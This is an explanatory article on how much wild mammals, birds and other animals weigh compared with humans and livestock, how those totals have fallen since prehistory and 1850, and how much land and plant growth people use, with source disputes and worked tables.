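Ten land species, out of more than 6,000, make up about 40% of the total weight of wild land mammals. The table lists the five species with the greatest combined weight on land and the five at sea, using figures from Greenspoon and colleagues.

| Species | Total weight (Mt) | Individuals (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| White-tailed deer | 2.7 | 45 |
| Wild boar | 1.9 | 30 |
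| African savanna elephant | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.6 | 20 |
| Mule deer | 0.5 | 7 |
| Fin whale | 8 | 0.1 |
| Sperm whale | 7 | 0.4 |
| Humpback whale | 4 | 0.1 |
| Antarctic minke whale | 3 | 0.5 |
| Blue whale | 3 | 0.05 |

Even-hoofed mammals, the order that includes deer and pigs, make up about half the weight of wild land mammals. Rodents contribute 16%, elephants 8%, and bats and marsupials 7% each, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals on Earth* (2025). Land carnivores, including lions, wolves and bears, make up only 3%. At sea, filter-feeding baleen whales account for about 60% of the weight of wild mammals. Some 100,000 fin whales weigh about three times as much as 45 million white-tailed deer.

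The research group has since cut its estimate of the wild boar population from 30 million to 20 million, which lowers their total weight only slightly, to 1.7 Mt. The kangaroo counts date from 2011 and cover only the areas where Australia allows commercial hunting, so they are probably too low.

Some species that contribute a lot to the 20 Mt have gained from human changes to the landscape, so the figure is not the weight of untouched wildlife. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered to roughly their numbers before European colonisation, probably helped by the loss of wolves. The boar figure includes feral pigs that people introduced to Australia and North America. About 30% of wild land mammal species live in farmland, plantations or towns as well as in natural habitats.

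### The dispute over the counts

The Red List numbers are in some respects a weak basis for estimating the total mass of wild mammals. Assessors collect them to judge how close a species is to extinction. Clark (2023), in the independent commentary *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, gives the example of the African savanna elephant, which is one of the easiest mammals to count because observers can see it from the air. Even so, one assessment lists its sources as "identification of individual animals, aerial counts, dung counts, and guesses", and includes a warning not to treat its population figures as concrete estimates. White-tailed deer are much harder to count because they blend into their surroundings and avoid the places and times where observers look. Camera traps record how active animals are, but usually not how many there are per square kilometre.

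Clark expects the errors to be massive and doubts that they cancel out in a global sum. Random errors largely cancel when researchers add up thousands of species, but if every survey misses a third of the animals, the total is also a third too low. Greenspoon and colleagues allowed for such shared errors by adding up the ends of the intervals, but this works only if the true populations of counted species mostly lie between half and twice the estimates.

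The ecologist Luca Santini and colleagues went further and argued that Red List totals should not be used for this purpose at all. They preferred to take the densities field researchers measured at particular sites and multiply them by the size of each species' range. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues repeated that calculation and got 55 Mt for 158 species, more than twice their own total for all 4,805.

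The reply argues that this result is implausible. About 85% of the 55 Mt comes from ten large species that experts have surveyed closely. For the blue wildebeest, one of the world's best-monitored mammals, the local-density method gives a population ten times the accepted figure. It also implies that Australia has roughly half a billion eastern grey kangaroos, or 20 for every person. The official count may well be too low, but hardly by that much.

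Measured local densities tend to be too high, partly because researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful. Suppose a species lives at 10 animals per square kilometre in the best tenth of its range and at 1 per square kilometre everywhere else. Its average density is 1.9, so applying the density from the best areas to the whole range would overestimate the population more than fivefold. Some of the measurements also date from as far back as 1970, before many populations declined.

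Santini and colleagues also said that the interval understated the uncertainty and that they could not reproduce the figures for seven of the ten heaviest marine mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues replied that the published uncertainty for the heaviest species was always less than twofold, so their own allowance was generous. They found some mistakes in the marine figures, but correcting them changed the marine total by less than 1%.

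The reply is convincing for the large, well-studied species, where experts have counts to check against, but less so for the rest. The model's densities are based on the Red List totals, so if those are generally too low, its predictions for the 4,413 uncounted species will be too, and there are no expert counts to reveal the error. About 20 Mt is still the better estimate for land, but the true uncertainty may well be wider than 13 to 38 Mt.

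Even if the critics were right, humans and livestock would still far outweigh wild land mammals. If the 158 species really weigh 55 Mt, wild land mammals would make up at least 5% of land mammal weight instead of 2%, and humans and livestock would outweigh them by at most about 19 to 1 instead of 51 to 1. If the total weight of every land species were five times what Greenspoon and colleagues estimate, wild land mammals would weigh 100 Mt and their share would be about 9%. They would have to weigh 51 times the estimate to match humans and livestock, and nobody in the dispute claims nearly that much. A higher total today would matter more for estimates of how much has been lost, because the same starting figure would imply a smaller decline.

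### Wild birds and poultry

Domestic birds probably outweigh wild birds too, though the evidence is much weaker. Poultry, mostly chickens, weigh about 30 Mt. Bar-On and colleagues estimated the total weight of wild birds using two methods and got very different results.

The first method starts from an earlier estimate of 200 to 400 billion wild birds worldwide, which other researchers extrapolated from bird densities in different regions and habitats. Multiplying the midpoint by an average weight of about 80 grams, based on British birds, gives 24 Mt. The second method extends results from the body weights and densities of about 900 species to all known species, and gives 5 Mt. The final figure, about 11 Mt, is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

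*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts wild birds at about 3 Mt, lower than either earlier estimate.

| Estimate of wild birds | Weight (Mt) | Wild share if poultry weigh 30 Mt |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 3 | 9% |
| Bar-On and colleagues, from about 900 species | 5 | 14% |
| Bar-On and colleagues, final figure | 11 | 27% |
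| Bar-On and colleagues, from global bird numbers | 24 | 44% |

Our World in Data concludes that poultry outweigh wild birds whichever estimate is used. That holds for every row in the table, but the ranking is less certain than for mammals. Our World in Data also mentions a recent estimate of 50 billion wild birds, with a range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion, but other researchers strongly criticised it. At 80 grams each, 2.1 trillion birds would weigh 168 Mt, more than five times as much as all poultry. Few ornithologists would defend that number, but the width of the range shows that the total is poorly known.

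### Fish, insects and other animals

Mammals and birds are only a small part of animal life. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all animals together contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, with an uncertainty of about fivefold in either direction.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Marine arthropods, such as krill and other crustaceans | 1 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders | 0.2 |
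| Segmented worms | 0.2 |
| Molluscs | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Humans and livestock together outweigh all other vertebrates except fish, but they make up only about 6% or 7% of animal biomass. Antarctic krill, a single species of crustacean, contain about 0.05 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as humans. Wild mammals and birds together make up only 0.38% of animal biomass, according to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*, so losing all of them would barely change the total.

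The claim that humans and livestock make up about 95% of mammals by weight therefore cannot be extended to all animals. It mainly describes large warm-blooded animals, which compete with people and cattle for much of the same land and food. A mammal-only comparison would not show a collapse in fish or insects. Even the broader comparison leaves out amphibians, whose total weight is poorly known. Bar-On and colleagues judged it negligible beside that of all animals, but amphibian populations are falling dramatically.

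## How the weight of wild mammals has changed

Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes (Mt) in 1850, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 Mt, while humans and domesticated mammals together weigh about 1,100 Mt. These estimates come from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, by the group that produced the present-day census.

| Group | 1850 (Mt) | Today (Mt) | Change |
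|---|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 | −60% |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 | −70% |
| Humans | 50 | 420 | About 8 times as much |
| Domesticated mammals | 150 | 680 | About 5 times as much |

The land and human figures come from Pinnock's *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (2025), and the marine figures come from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The figures for domesticated mammals are the combined totals minus the human figures. All figures are rounded, which is why the wild figures for 1850 add up to 180 Mt instead of 200 Mt.

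The wild share of all mammal weight fell from about half to about 5%, mostly because the weight of humans and livestock grew. If wild mammals still weighed 200 Mt, they would make up only 15% of all mammal weight today. If they had shrunk to 60 Mt while humans and livestock had stayed at 200 Mt, their share would be 23%.

### How researchers reconstructed 1850

The human figures are the most reliable. They come from population records and reconstructions, including the History Database of the Global Environment, according to Nature Asia's press release *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025). The population grew from 1.2 billion to more than 8 billion and the average person became about 30% heavier, which together explain the roughly eightfold rise in total human weight.

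The researchers found historical population estimates for only 37 large species of wild land mammals, out of about 6,400 known today. They assumed that the weight of all the other species had not changed since 1850, so the whole fall from 50 to 20 Mt comes from those 37 species at most.

Pinnock notes that this assumption may understate the decline. If the other species weigh 10 Mt today but weighed 20 Mt in 1850, the land total for 1850 would be 60 Mt, and the fall would be 67% instead of 60%. The assumption could also overstate the decline, because some small mammals do well on farmland.

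The loss of African elephants explains more than half of the decline in the total weight of wild land mammals since 1850. African elephants together weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. That is about 20 Mt, or two fifths of the land total for 1850. African savanna elephants now weigh 1.3 Mt.

Past elephant numbers are very uncertain. The present-day census implies an average weight of 2.6 tonnes, so 20 Mt would be fewer than 8 million elephants. But *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* cites an estimate of about 27 million, based on the ivory trade of the 19th and early 20th centuries. That many elephants would weigh about 70 Mt, more than the 50 Mt the reconstruction gives for all wild land mammals in 1850. Similarly, Manzano and colleagues give a density and range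 for North American bison before 1800 that imply a total weight of about 32 Mt. Hunters may have killed many elephants and bison by 1850, so these estimates do not refute the 50 Mt figure, but they suggest it is more likely to be too low than too high.

The estimated decline also depends on the present-day census, which has an interval of 13 to 38 Mt for wild land mammals. If the error lies entirely in the species that the researchers held constant, it shifts the 1850 total by the same amount, and the loss stays at 30 Mt. The decline would then be 70% if the present-day total is 13 Mt and 44% if it is 38 Mt.

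The researchers acknowledge that their historical estimates rely on limited data. In their abstract, they say only that the total weight of wild mammals fell by more than half, while their institute's press release puts the fall at 70%. "More than half" is the better summary, because the difference between 50% and 70% depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time.

### Whaling and the partial recovery

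Most of the decline in the total weight of wild mammals since 1850 happened in the sea, mainly because of whaling. Whalers had hunted for centuries, but inventions such as the exploding harpoon let them kill the largest and fastest whales in great numbers. The worst losses came in the mid-20th century. Restrictions began in the 1960s, and a whaling moratorium followed in 1986.

Historical whale numbers are easier to estimate than those of most land mammals because whalers kept records of their catches. The researchers combined these records with population estimates in a model. At their simplest, such models add past catches to the current population and subtract natural growth. Suppose 1,000 whales are alive today, whalers killed 5,000 over the past century, and births exceeded natural deaths by 2,000 over the same period. The population must have started at 4,000. If whalers also killed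 1,000 that they never reported, it started at 5,000, so missing records make the estimate of the original population too low. A wrong estimate of how fast whales breed also changes the result.

The largest whales declined the most. Blue, humpback, fin and sperm whales once made up 80% of marine mammal weight, according to Pinnock, or about 104 Mt of the 130 Mt in 1850. In the present-day census, these four species total 22 Mt, a fall of nearly 80%. The total weight of all other marine mammals has fallen by about a third.

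The total weight of marine mammals has increased moderately in recent decades but remains at about 30% of its 1850 level. Slow breeding limits how fast whales can recover. A population that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, so it would little more than double in four decades without hunting.

An older estimate by Bar-On and colleagues put the marine decline at about 80%, from 0.02 to 0.004 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 120 to 24 Mt of body weight. The newer estimate starts from a similar weight, 130 Mt in 1850, but gives a smaller decline of 70%, mainly because its figure for today's marine mammals is higher. That figure has an interval of 20 to 80 Mt, so if the 1850 figure is right, the loss could be anywhere from 38% to 85%.

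### Fish and other large ocean animals

Fishing has removed far more weight from the sea than whaling has. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* (Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) sorts marine life into size classes, each covering a tenfold range of body weight. It estimates that before industrial fishing and whaling, most classes each held about a billion tonnes, so krill-sized animals together weighed about as much as tuna-sized ones.

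Fish above 10 grams and marine mammals have since lost about 60% of their combined weight, or some 2 billion tonnes. The largest size classes have lost nearly 90% since 1800, and the top third of the size range no longer fits the old pattern.

These figures are less certain than those for whales because nobody can count the world's fish. Hatton and colleagues instead used two global models constrained with catch data. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that fish lost only 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to about a third of the 2 billion tonnes of body weight. Both estimates still far exceed the roughly 90 million tonnes that marine mammals have lost.

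People have shrunk the populations of large marine animals by far more than the seafood they gain could explain. Hatton and colleagues estimate that the missing fish and mammals would have used up to 14 billion tonnes of food a year, whereas fishing supplies about 0.1 billion tonnes. Humans, who together weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes, did not take the place of these animals, so much of the food that once reached them must now go elsewhere in the ocean.

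### The 85% decline since prehistory

The best-known figure for the loss of wild land mammals is 85%, measured from before the great extinctions of large animals. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) dates the decline from about 50,000 years ago, and Our World in Data from 100,000 years ago. Both took the figure from Bar-On and colleagues, who compared their own estimate for today with one that they derived from Barnosky's work:

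1 − (0.003 ÷ 0.02) = 85%

Both numbers are in billions of tonnes of carbon and have only one significant digit. The 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the 0.003 anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, so rounding alone allows a decline of 77% to 90%. Bar-On and colleagues also warned that prehuman values are very hard to estimate accurately.

Barnosky had no direct evidence of how many mammoths or ground sloths there were, so he worked from the species known to have existed and from equations that relate an animal's size to its population density. He also tested other assumptions, and under all of them total weight fell sharply between about 15,500 and 11,500 years ago. The timing and direction of the fall are therefore more certain than the number of tonnes.

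Sources disagree even on what his estimate was. Our World in Data gives it as about 120 Mt of body weight, while Manzano and colleagues read about 200 Mt from the same paper. The higher figure implies a decline of 90%.

In Barnosky's estimate, the total weight of wild megafauna hardly changes after the crash, because the number of surviving species stays at about 183. This is probably a weakness of the method, since an estimate that depends on which species exist can count a rare survivor almost as much as a common one. Our World in Data instead shows a further long decline, from about 120 Mt to 90 Mt by 10,000 years ago, and then to 50 Mt by 1850. It also gives a wider range for the first stage's loss, 25% to 50%.

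Taken at face value, these totals imply that wild land mammals lost 30 Mt over about 90,000 years, another 40 Mt over the next 10,000 years, and 30 Mt in the 170 years since 1850. The totals come from different studies, so the exact losses are unreliable. But the annual loss since 1850 is so much higher than in the earlier periods that even large errors would be unlikely to change which period had the fastest decline.

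### Were the prehistoric herds much larger?

Manzano and colleagues estimate that the prehistoric herds weighed about 700 Mt. They assign some 620 Mt of that to open country, at 10 tonnes per square kilometre. The other 70 Mt or so comes from assuming 1 tonne per square kilometre on the remaining 71 million square kilometres of land outside Greenland and Antarctica.

Manzano and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. The first is the mammoth steppe, which covered up to 30 million square kilometres. At 10 tonnes per square kilometre, it would have held 300 Mt, more than either reading of Barnosky's total for the whole world. The second is a 2016 estimate of about 800 Mt, which other researchers compared with the methane trapped in ancient ice. Plant-eaters give off methane as they digest, so more animals should leave more methane in the air. This method is useful because it does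 not depend on fossils, but wetlands also produce methane, and the two sources are difficult to separate.

The weakest point is the density of 10 tonnes, which comes partly from East African reserves that may be unusually rich in animals. The average for African protected areas of medium and high plant productivity is about 7 tonnes. Manzano and colleagues think this average is too low because farms surround many reserves and block migration. A density of 7 tonnes would still give about 500 Mt. A total of 200 Mt would require a density of about 2 tonnes in open country, which is lower than even the average for Africa's least productive protected areas.

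A third method infers past population sizes from genomes. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* converts these into numbers of animals, using today's counts to set the scale. It estimates that megafauna contained about 0.03 billion tonnes of carbon before 100,000 years ago, or roughly 200 Mt of body weight, and that their total weight has since fallen by 95%.

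The same study also used a different scale, based on historical numbers of bison and elephants, and got 3 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 20,000 Mt of body weight, and more carbon than Bar-On and colleagues estimate for all animals alive today. Spread over the land area that Manzano and colleagues used, it comes to about 150 tonnes per square kilometre, compared with 21 in the densest reserve they list. The larger estimate is therefore hard to believe, but it shows how much a genetic estimate depends on the method used to convert DNA data into numbers of animals.

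Dirzo and colleagues estimate that 11,000 years ago vertebrates weighed about 300 Mt in total, excluding birds, amphibians and seals. Their figures imply that the weight of wild animals had fallen by about 94% by 2015. But they also imply about 1,400 Mt of domesticated animals, more than double the weight of livestock in the census, so the figures deserve less confidence.

### How the baseline changes the percentage lost

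The table compares the census figure of 20 Mt for today's wild land mammals with five possible starting weights.

| Baseline | Starting weight (Mt) | Lost by today |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extinctions, Manzano and colleagues | 700 | 97% |
| Before the extinctions, Barnosky as Manzano and colleagues read him | 200 | 90% |
| Before the extinctions, Barnosky as Our World in Data reads him | 120 | 83% |
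| 10,000 years ago, Our World in Data | 90 | 78% |
| 1850, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* | 50 | 60% |

The third row gives 83% instead of the familiar 85% only because of rounding. The first row covers only large plant-eaters, so the true loss on that estimate would be slightly greater.

The size of prehistoric herds is disputed, but raising the starting weight almost sixfold, from 120 to 700 Mt, only raises the loss from 83% to 97%. The surviving share changes much more proportionally, falling from 17% to 3%. In every row of the table, wild land mammals have lost more than half their total weight.

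### Testing replacement against addition

The total weight of land mammals, including people and livestock, has risen from about 250 Mt in 1850 to about 1,100 Mt today, so people and livestock have added more weight than wild mammals have lost. On Our World in Data's reading of Barnosky, the total before the extinctions was only 120 Mt.

We can set an upper limit on replacement by assuming that each tonne of wild land mammals lost made room for one tonne of people or domesticated mammals. We exclude whales because cattle could not have eaten their food.

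| Starting point | Wild land mammals lost (Mt) | Humans and domesticated mammals gained (Mt) | Most that replacement can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 30 | 900 | 3% |
| Before the extinctions, 120 Mt | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| Before the extinctions, 200 Mt | 180 | 1,100 | 16% |
| Before the extinctions, 700 Mt | 680 | 1,100 | 62% |

Most of the weight that humans and livestock have gained since 1850 clearly did not replace wild mammals. Even if wild land mammals weighed three times the published estimate in 1850, replacement could explain only about 14% of the gain. Over the longer period, the share that replacement could explain depends on how much the prehistoric herds weighed, which is disputed. It could be half of the gain only if wild land mammals once weighed about 570 Mt.

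Humans and their livestock were also slow to replace the lost megafauna. Dirzo and colleagues put the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. At 50 kg each, these people weighed 0.2 Mt in total, so they made up for only a tiny part of the lost weight. Barnosky estimates that humans and their livestock took about 9,700 years to bring the total weight of large animals back to its old level.

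Global totals also don't show the large differences between places. Manzano and colleagues compare today's livestock densities with estimates of how many wild plant-eaters the same places once supported.

| Place | Wild plant-eaters in the past (tonnes per km²) | Livestock today (tonnes per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | At least 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Uruguay and Buenos Aires | 10.4 | 27.5 |
| North American prairie | 10.3 | 13.1 |
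| Alaska and north-eastern Siberia | 8.8 to 10.5 | 0.1 |

On the prairie, cattle mostly replaced bison. In Britain, more than half of the livestock weight is in addition to what the wild mammals once weighed. In Alaska and Siberia, the large herds disappeared and almost nothing took their place.

Adding to the total weight of mammals can still harm wild animals. If a farmer clears a forest that held one tonne of wild mammals and raises twenty tonnes of cattle there, the total rises by nineteen tonnes, but the wild mammals are gone. Pinnock similarly argues that livestock don't directly replace wild animals tonne for tonne, but do need land and water that wild animals would otherwise use. The test therefore shows how much of the new weight replaced wild mammals, but it can't show how much of the loss of wild mammals was caused by farming.

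### Where the extra weight came from

Animals depend on plants for food, directly or through their prey, so their total weight can grow only if there is more plant food or they eat a larger share of it. Farmers achieved both by clearing land, breeding more productive crops and, later, adding synthetic fertiliser. The fertiliser supplies nitrogen in a form plants can absorb, which factories make from the air, mostly with natural gas. Fossil fuels also power tractors and the ships that carry feed. Imported feed lets a country keep more animals than its own land could support, and Manzano and colleagues give Britain and Spain as examples.

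In Barnosky's reconstruction, the total weight of large animals regained its old level only around the start of the Industrial Revolution and then rose steeply. He concludes that sunlight alone had set the earlier limit, and he predicts that the total will crash if fossil fuels run out and nothing replaces them.

His argument for that limit depends on the prehistoric total. If the original weight was about 200 Mt, the 250 Mt of 1850 is close to it. If it was 120 Mt, farmers had doubled it before synthetic fertiliser existed. If it was 700 Mt, land mammals in 1850 weighed only about a third of what the land could once support. Manzano and colleagues doubt that the pre-industrial total was so low and suspect that researchers have undercounted early livestock. A Spanish census of 1750, for example, implies 10.7 tonnes of livestock per square kilometre of grazed land, about the same as their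 figure for wild herds, though one unusually well-documented country is weak evidence for the whole world.

Fossil energy has also let people travel farther. Rosenberg and colleagues multiplied the weight of each group of animals by the distance it moves in a year. The total for humans is about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres, some 40 times the total for all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods combined. Even at the highest plausible figure for the wild animals, the human total is almost six times as large. Human movement has risen about 40-fold since 1850, as the total weight of humans grew roughly eightfold and the distance they travel, mostly by car and motorcycle, grew roughly fivefold. Over the same period, fishing and whaling cut the movement of marine animals by about 60%.

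## How much land, sea and plant growth humans have taken

Farmers use nearly half of the world's land, and people harvest or prevent between a fifth and a third of each year's plant growth on land. Published estimates of how much land is still wild range from a few percent to more than half, mostly because researchers define "wild" differently. They broadly agree on where the cities and fields are, but not on whether land still counts as wild if it has a few herders, a road, or no large animals left.

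### Farmland

In *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) divided the world's land into cells about a kilometre across and assigned every part of each cell to a use. They took each country's totals for cropland and pasture from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and used satellite maps to work out where that land was. The last column below, calculated from the dataset's totals, shows how much carbon plants would take up in a year if nobody used the land.

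| Use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Share of land | Potential plant growth (tonnes of carbon per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 12% | 550 |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 36% | 490 |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 15% | 730 |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 1% | 550 |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 36% | 320 |

Cropland and grazing land together make up 48% of the total. The grazing figure is less certain than the cropland figure because grazing land ranges from sown, fenced fields to semi-desert that herders cross once a year. Matej and colleagues also count open woodland and other leftover land as grazing land, on top of the official pasture totals. Older estimates of all farmland range from 50 to 60 million square kilometres, depending on what counts as pasture, compared with almost 63 million here.

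Some farmland figures are also percentages of a smaller total area. *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* reports that farming took up about 50% of habitable land in 2010. Habitable land excludes ice and barren ground, so the same farms make up a larger share of it. For example, 50 million square kilometres of farmland would be 38% of the land in the table, but 50% of habitable land if that covered 100 million square kilometres.

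### How researchers map human influence

Farmland figures exclude roads, mines, power lines and scattered settlements, so other researchers combine many signs of human activity into a single map. *Global human influence maps reveal clear opportunities* (Riggio, Baillie and colleagues, 2020) compares four such maps. All four use data on population density, cropland and built-up areas but combine them in different ways.

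The Human Footprint scores each square kilometre on eight pressures, including pasture, railways and night-time lights, and adds the scores into a total from 0 to 50. Global Human Modification estimates the proportion of each cell affected by each of 13 pressures, multiplies that proportion by the pressure's intensity, and combines the results into a number from 0 to 1. Anthromes, short for anthropogenic biomes, sorts land into 19 classes by population and land use. The fourth map, Low Impact Areas, starts with all land and removes every cell that has crops, buildings, night-time lights, forest cleared by people, or too many people or livestock.

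How much a road counts depends on the method. Suppose a road five metres wide crosses a square-kilometre cell of otherwise empty forest. The road covers 0.5% of the cell, so Global Human Modification gives the cell at most 0.005, which still counts as very low influence. In Low Impact Areas, any road rules a cell out of the very low class. The Human Footprint adds points for a major road and for the land near it, because roads give people access. Anthromes has no road data, so it does not count the road.

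Each map also needs a cut-off, and Riggio and colleagues used two for each, one for "low" influence and a stricter one for "very low". The table below lists both and several other definitions of wild or unused land. *Just ten percent of the global terrestrial protected area network* uses a later edition of the Human Footprint, and *Three global conditions for biodiversity conservation and sustainable use* divides the world into cities and farms, shared landscapes and large wild areas. Dirzo and colleagues cite IPBES for the estimate that people have altered 70% of the land where plants could grow. Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, use an updated version of Anthromes.

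| Measure | Land counts if it has | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| Low Impact Areas, low | Few people and no main use for human needs | 56.2% |
| Anthromes, low | At most remote grazing or sparse settlement | 53.6% |
| Unfarmed land, Matej and colleagues | No crops or grazing | 52% |
| Human Footprint 2009, low | A score of 3 or less | 49.2% |
| Global Human Modification, low | A value of 0.1 or less | 47.8% |
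| Human Footprint 2013 | A score below 4 | 41.6% |
| Wilderness, Matej and colleagues | No crops, grazing, forestry or buildings | 36% |
| Low Impact Areas, very low | Under one person and one farm animal per km², and no roads | 33.8% |
| Unaltered land, IPBES | No significant alteration | 30% |
| Large wild areas, *Three global conditions* | Almost no people or farming | 26.5% |
| Human Footprint 2009, very low | A score of 0 | 25.3% |
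| Anthromes, very low | No people or substantial land use | 24.5% |
| Global Human Modification, very low | A value of 0.01 or less | 19.8% |
| Wildlands 2017, Ellis and colleagues | No people, crops, pasture or towns | 19% |

The share of land counted as having low human influence depends more on the cut-off than on the map. Raising the Human Footprint cut-off from 0 to 3 almost doubles that share, from 25% to 49%. At a given level of strictness, the four maps that Riggio and colleagues compared differ by at most 14 percentage points. It is therefore correct to say both that about half of the land has low human influence and that only about a quarter has very low influence.

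The maps agree more about how much land is wild than about which land it is. Anthromes and the Human Footprint each put about 25% of land in the very low class, but their overlap implies that only about 18% is in that class on both. At the looser cut-off, at least three of the four maps agree on 46% of land. The maps share several kinds of input, so their estimates are only partly independent, although Riggio and colleagues describe them as independent.

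The share of land below the Human Footprint's cut-off is 49% in the 2009 edition and 42% in the 2013 edition, which uses almost the same cut-off. A real loss of 7 or 8 percentage points would be about 10 million square kilometres in four years, the area of Canada. Differences in the data and in the land each study included more likely explain most of the gap, so the two editions are not good evidence of a trend.

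### Which land is left

Most of the land that people have left alone is cold or dry. Riggio and colleagues found only four types of environment where most of the maps showed very low human influence over at least half of the area: tundra, boreal forest, desert and temperate conifer forest. On most maps, less than 1% of temperate grassland and of tropical dry forest had very low human influence.

This land also produces less food. In the data from Matej and colleagues, wilderness covers 36% of the land but would account for only 24% of its potential plant growth. The potential growth on a square kilometre of wilderness is a little under 60% of that on an average square kilometre of the land in use. *Three global conditions* reports a similar pattern for vertebrates. An area of 100 square kilometres has on average 229 species in cities and farms, 193 in shared landscapes and 102 in large wild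 areas. Warm, wet places support more species to begin with, and people prefer to farm there, so these counts don't show that farming is good for animals. Because land varies this much, saving half of it would not necessarily save half of the animals or species.

The size of each piece of intact land also matters, especially for animals that migrate or need large territories. Allan, Venter and Watson (2017), in *Temporally inter-comparable maps of terrestrial wilderness and the Last of the Wild*, count land as wilderness only if it lies in an unbroken block of more than 10,000 square kilometres with no mapped human pressure. *Just ten percent of the global terrestrial protected area network* found that only 9.7% of the world's protected land is connected to other protected areas by intact land that animals could travel through. The share is 0.5% in Africa and 0.3% in Europe.

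### Twelve thousand years of land use

Ellis and colleagues tested whether wild land has been lost through the recent conversion of places that nobody had used before. They used HYDE 3.2, a model that reconstructs where people lived and farmed over the last 12,000 years. They divided all land outside Antarctica into hexagons of about 96 square kilometres and sorted them into three groups. Wildlands have no people, crops, pasture or towns. Cultured land has people, but farms and towns cover less than 20% of it. On intensive land, farms and towns cover 20% or more.

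By this reconstruction, uninhabited wildlands covered 27.5% of the land 12,000 years ago and 19% in 2017, a fall of less than a third. Over the same period, intensively used land grew from almost nothing to 51%, mostly where people already lived. The change was gradual until the late 19th century, then sped up, and levelled off around the middle of the 20th century as farmers began to get more food from existing farmland. People now use 84% of grasslands and savannas intensively, compared with 65% of temperate woodlands.

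Ellis and colleagues attribute today's losses of wildlife to much heavier use of land that earlier societies had lived on for thousands of years, often after colonists took it from them, and only rarely to the destruction of untouched habitats. They argue that the idea of untouched wilderness has done harm, because governments have used it to justify removing Indigenous people from their land and suppressing the fires that those people used to manage it. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* similarly describes landscapes that look pristine but that people had shaped to make food easier to find.

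The 27.5% figure depends heavily on the model. An earlier version, HYDE 3.1, had wildlands covering 82% of the land 8,000 years ago. The newer version spreads small populations much more widely, which accounts for most of the difference. Ellis and colleagues think even the new figure is too high. For example, the model leaves nearly half of North America and Oceania empty 12,000 years ago, which conflicts with archaeological evidence that people lived across much of those regions.

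A more serious difficulty is what "inhabited" means. A hexagon no longer counts as wild if the model puts anyone in it. A band of 25 hunter-gatherers who roamed over 1,000 square kilometres would turn about ten hexagons from wildlands into cultured land. Ellis and colleagues infer that people shaped all inhabited land, since societies of that time burned vegetation, hunted, and moved plants and animals around. This is plausible, but the model shows only where people lived, not how much they changed the land. *Legacy effects of selective coppicing on forest regeneration in Bronze Age Italy* reports that some researchers think only recent economic growth altered ecosystems drastically, while others trace irreversible changes back to the first farmers.

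A map of the world 12,000 years ago is a poor baseline for wildlife, even where it shows hardly any farms, because a sparse population of hunters can wipe out large animals. Australia's largest animals had already been gone for tens of thousands of years by then. An earlier date may not be free of human influence either. *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* notes that some archaeologists trace human changes to ecosystems back well beyond 10,000 years, though the effects of people are hard to separate from those of climate and grazing animals.

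### How to measure the plant growth that people take

Measurements of area count a hectare of wheat the same as a hectare of lightly grazed hillside. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) instead measures how much of the year's plant growth people take. Net primary production is the carbon plants take up in a year minus what they use to stay alive. Almost all land animals depend on it, directly or through their prey.

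People reduce the amount left for other species in two ways. They harvest plants, and they turn land over to uses on which less grows. HANPP adds the two together:

HANPP = harvest + (potential growth − actual growth)

Potential growth is how much plants would grow if nobody used the land. Researchers estimate it with a computer model of vegetation. Harvest includes crops, timber, the grass that livestock eat, and plants that people cut or burn without using.

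Suppose a hectare of natural forest would grow 6 tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer clears it, plants a crop that grows only 4 tonnes, and harvests 2.5 of them. HANPP is then 2.5 + (6 − 4) = 4.5 tonnes, or 75% of potential growth, leaving 1.5 tonnes for other species. The table compares this field with other uses of the same hectare.

| Use of the hectare | Actual growth (tonnes) | Harvest (tonnes) | HANPP (tonnes) | HANPP (% of potential) | Left for other species (tonnes) |
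|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched forest | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| Lightly logged forest | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12% | 5.3 |
| Low-yield field | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Irrigated, fertilised field | 7 | 5 | 4 | 67% | 2 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 0 |

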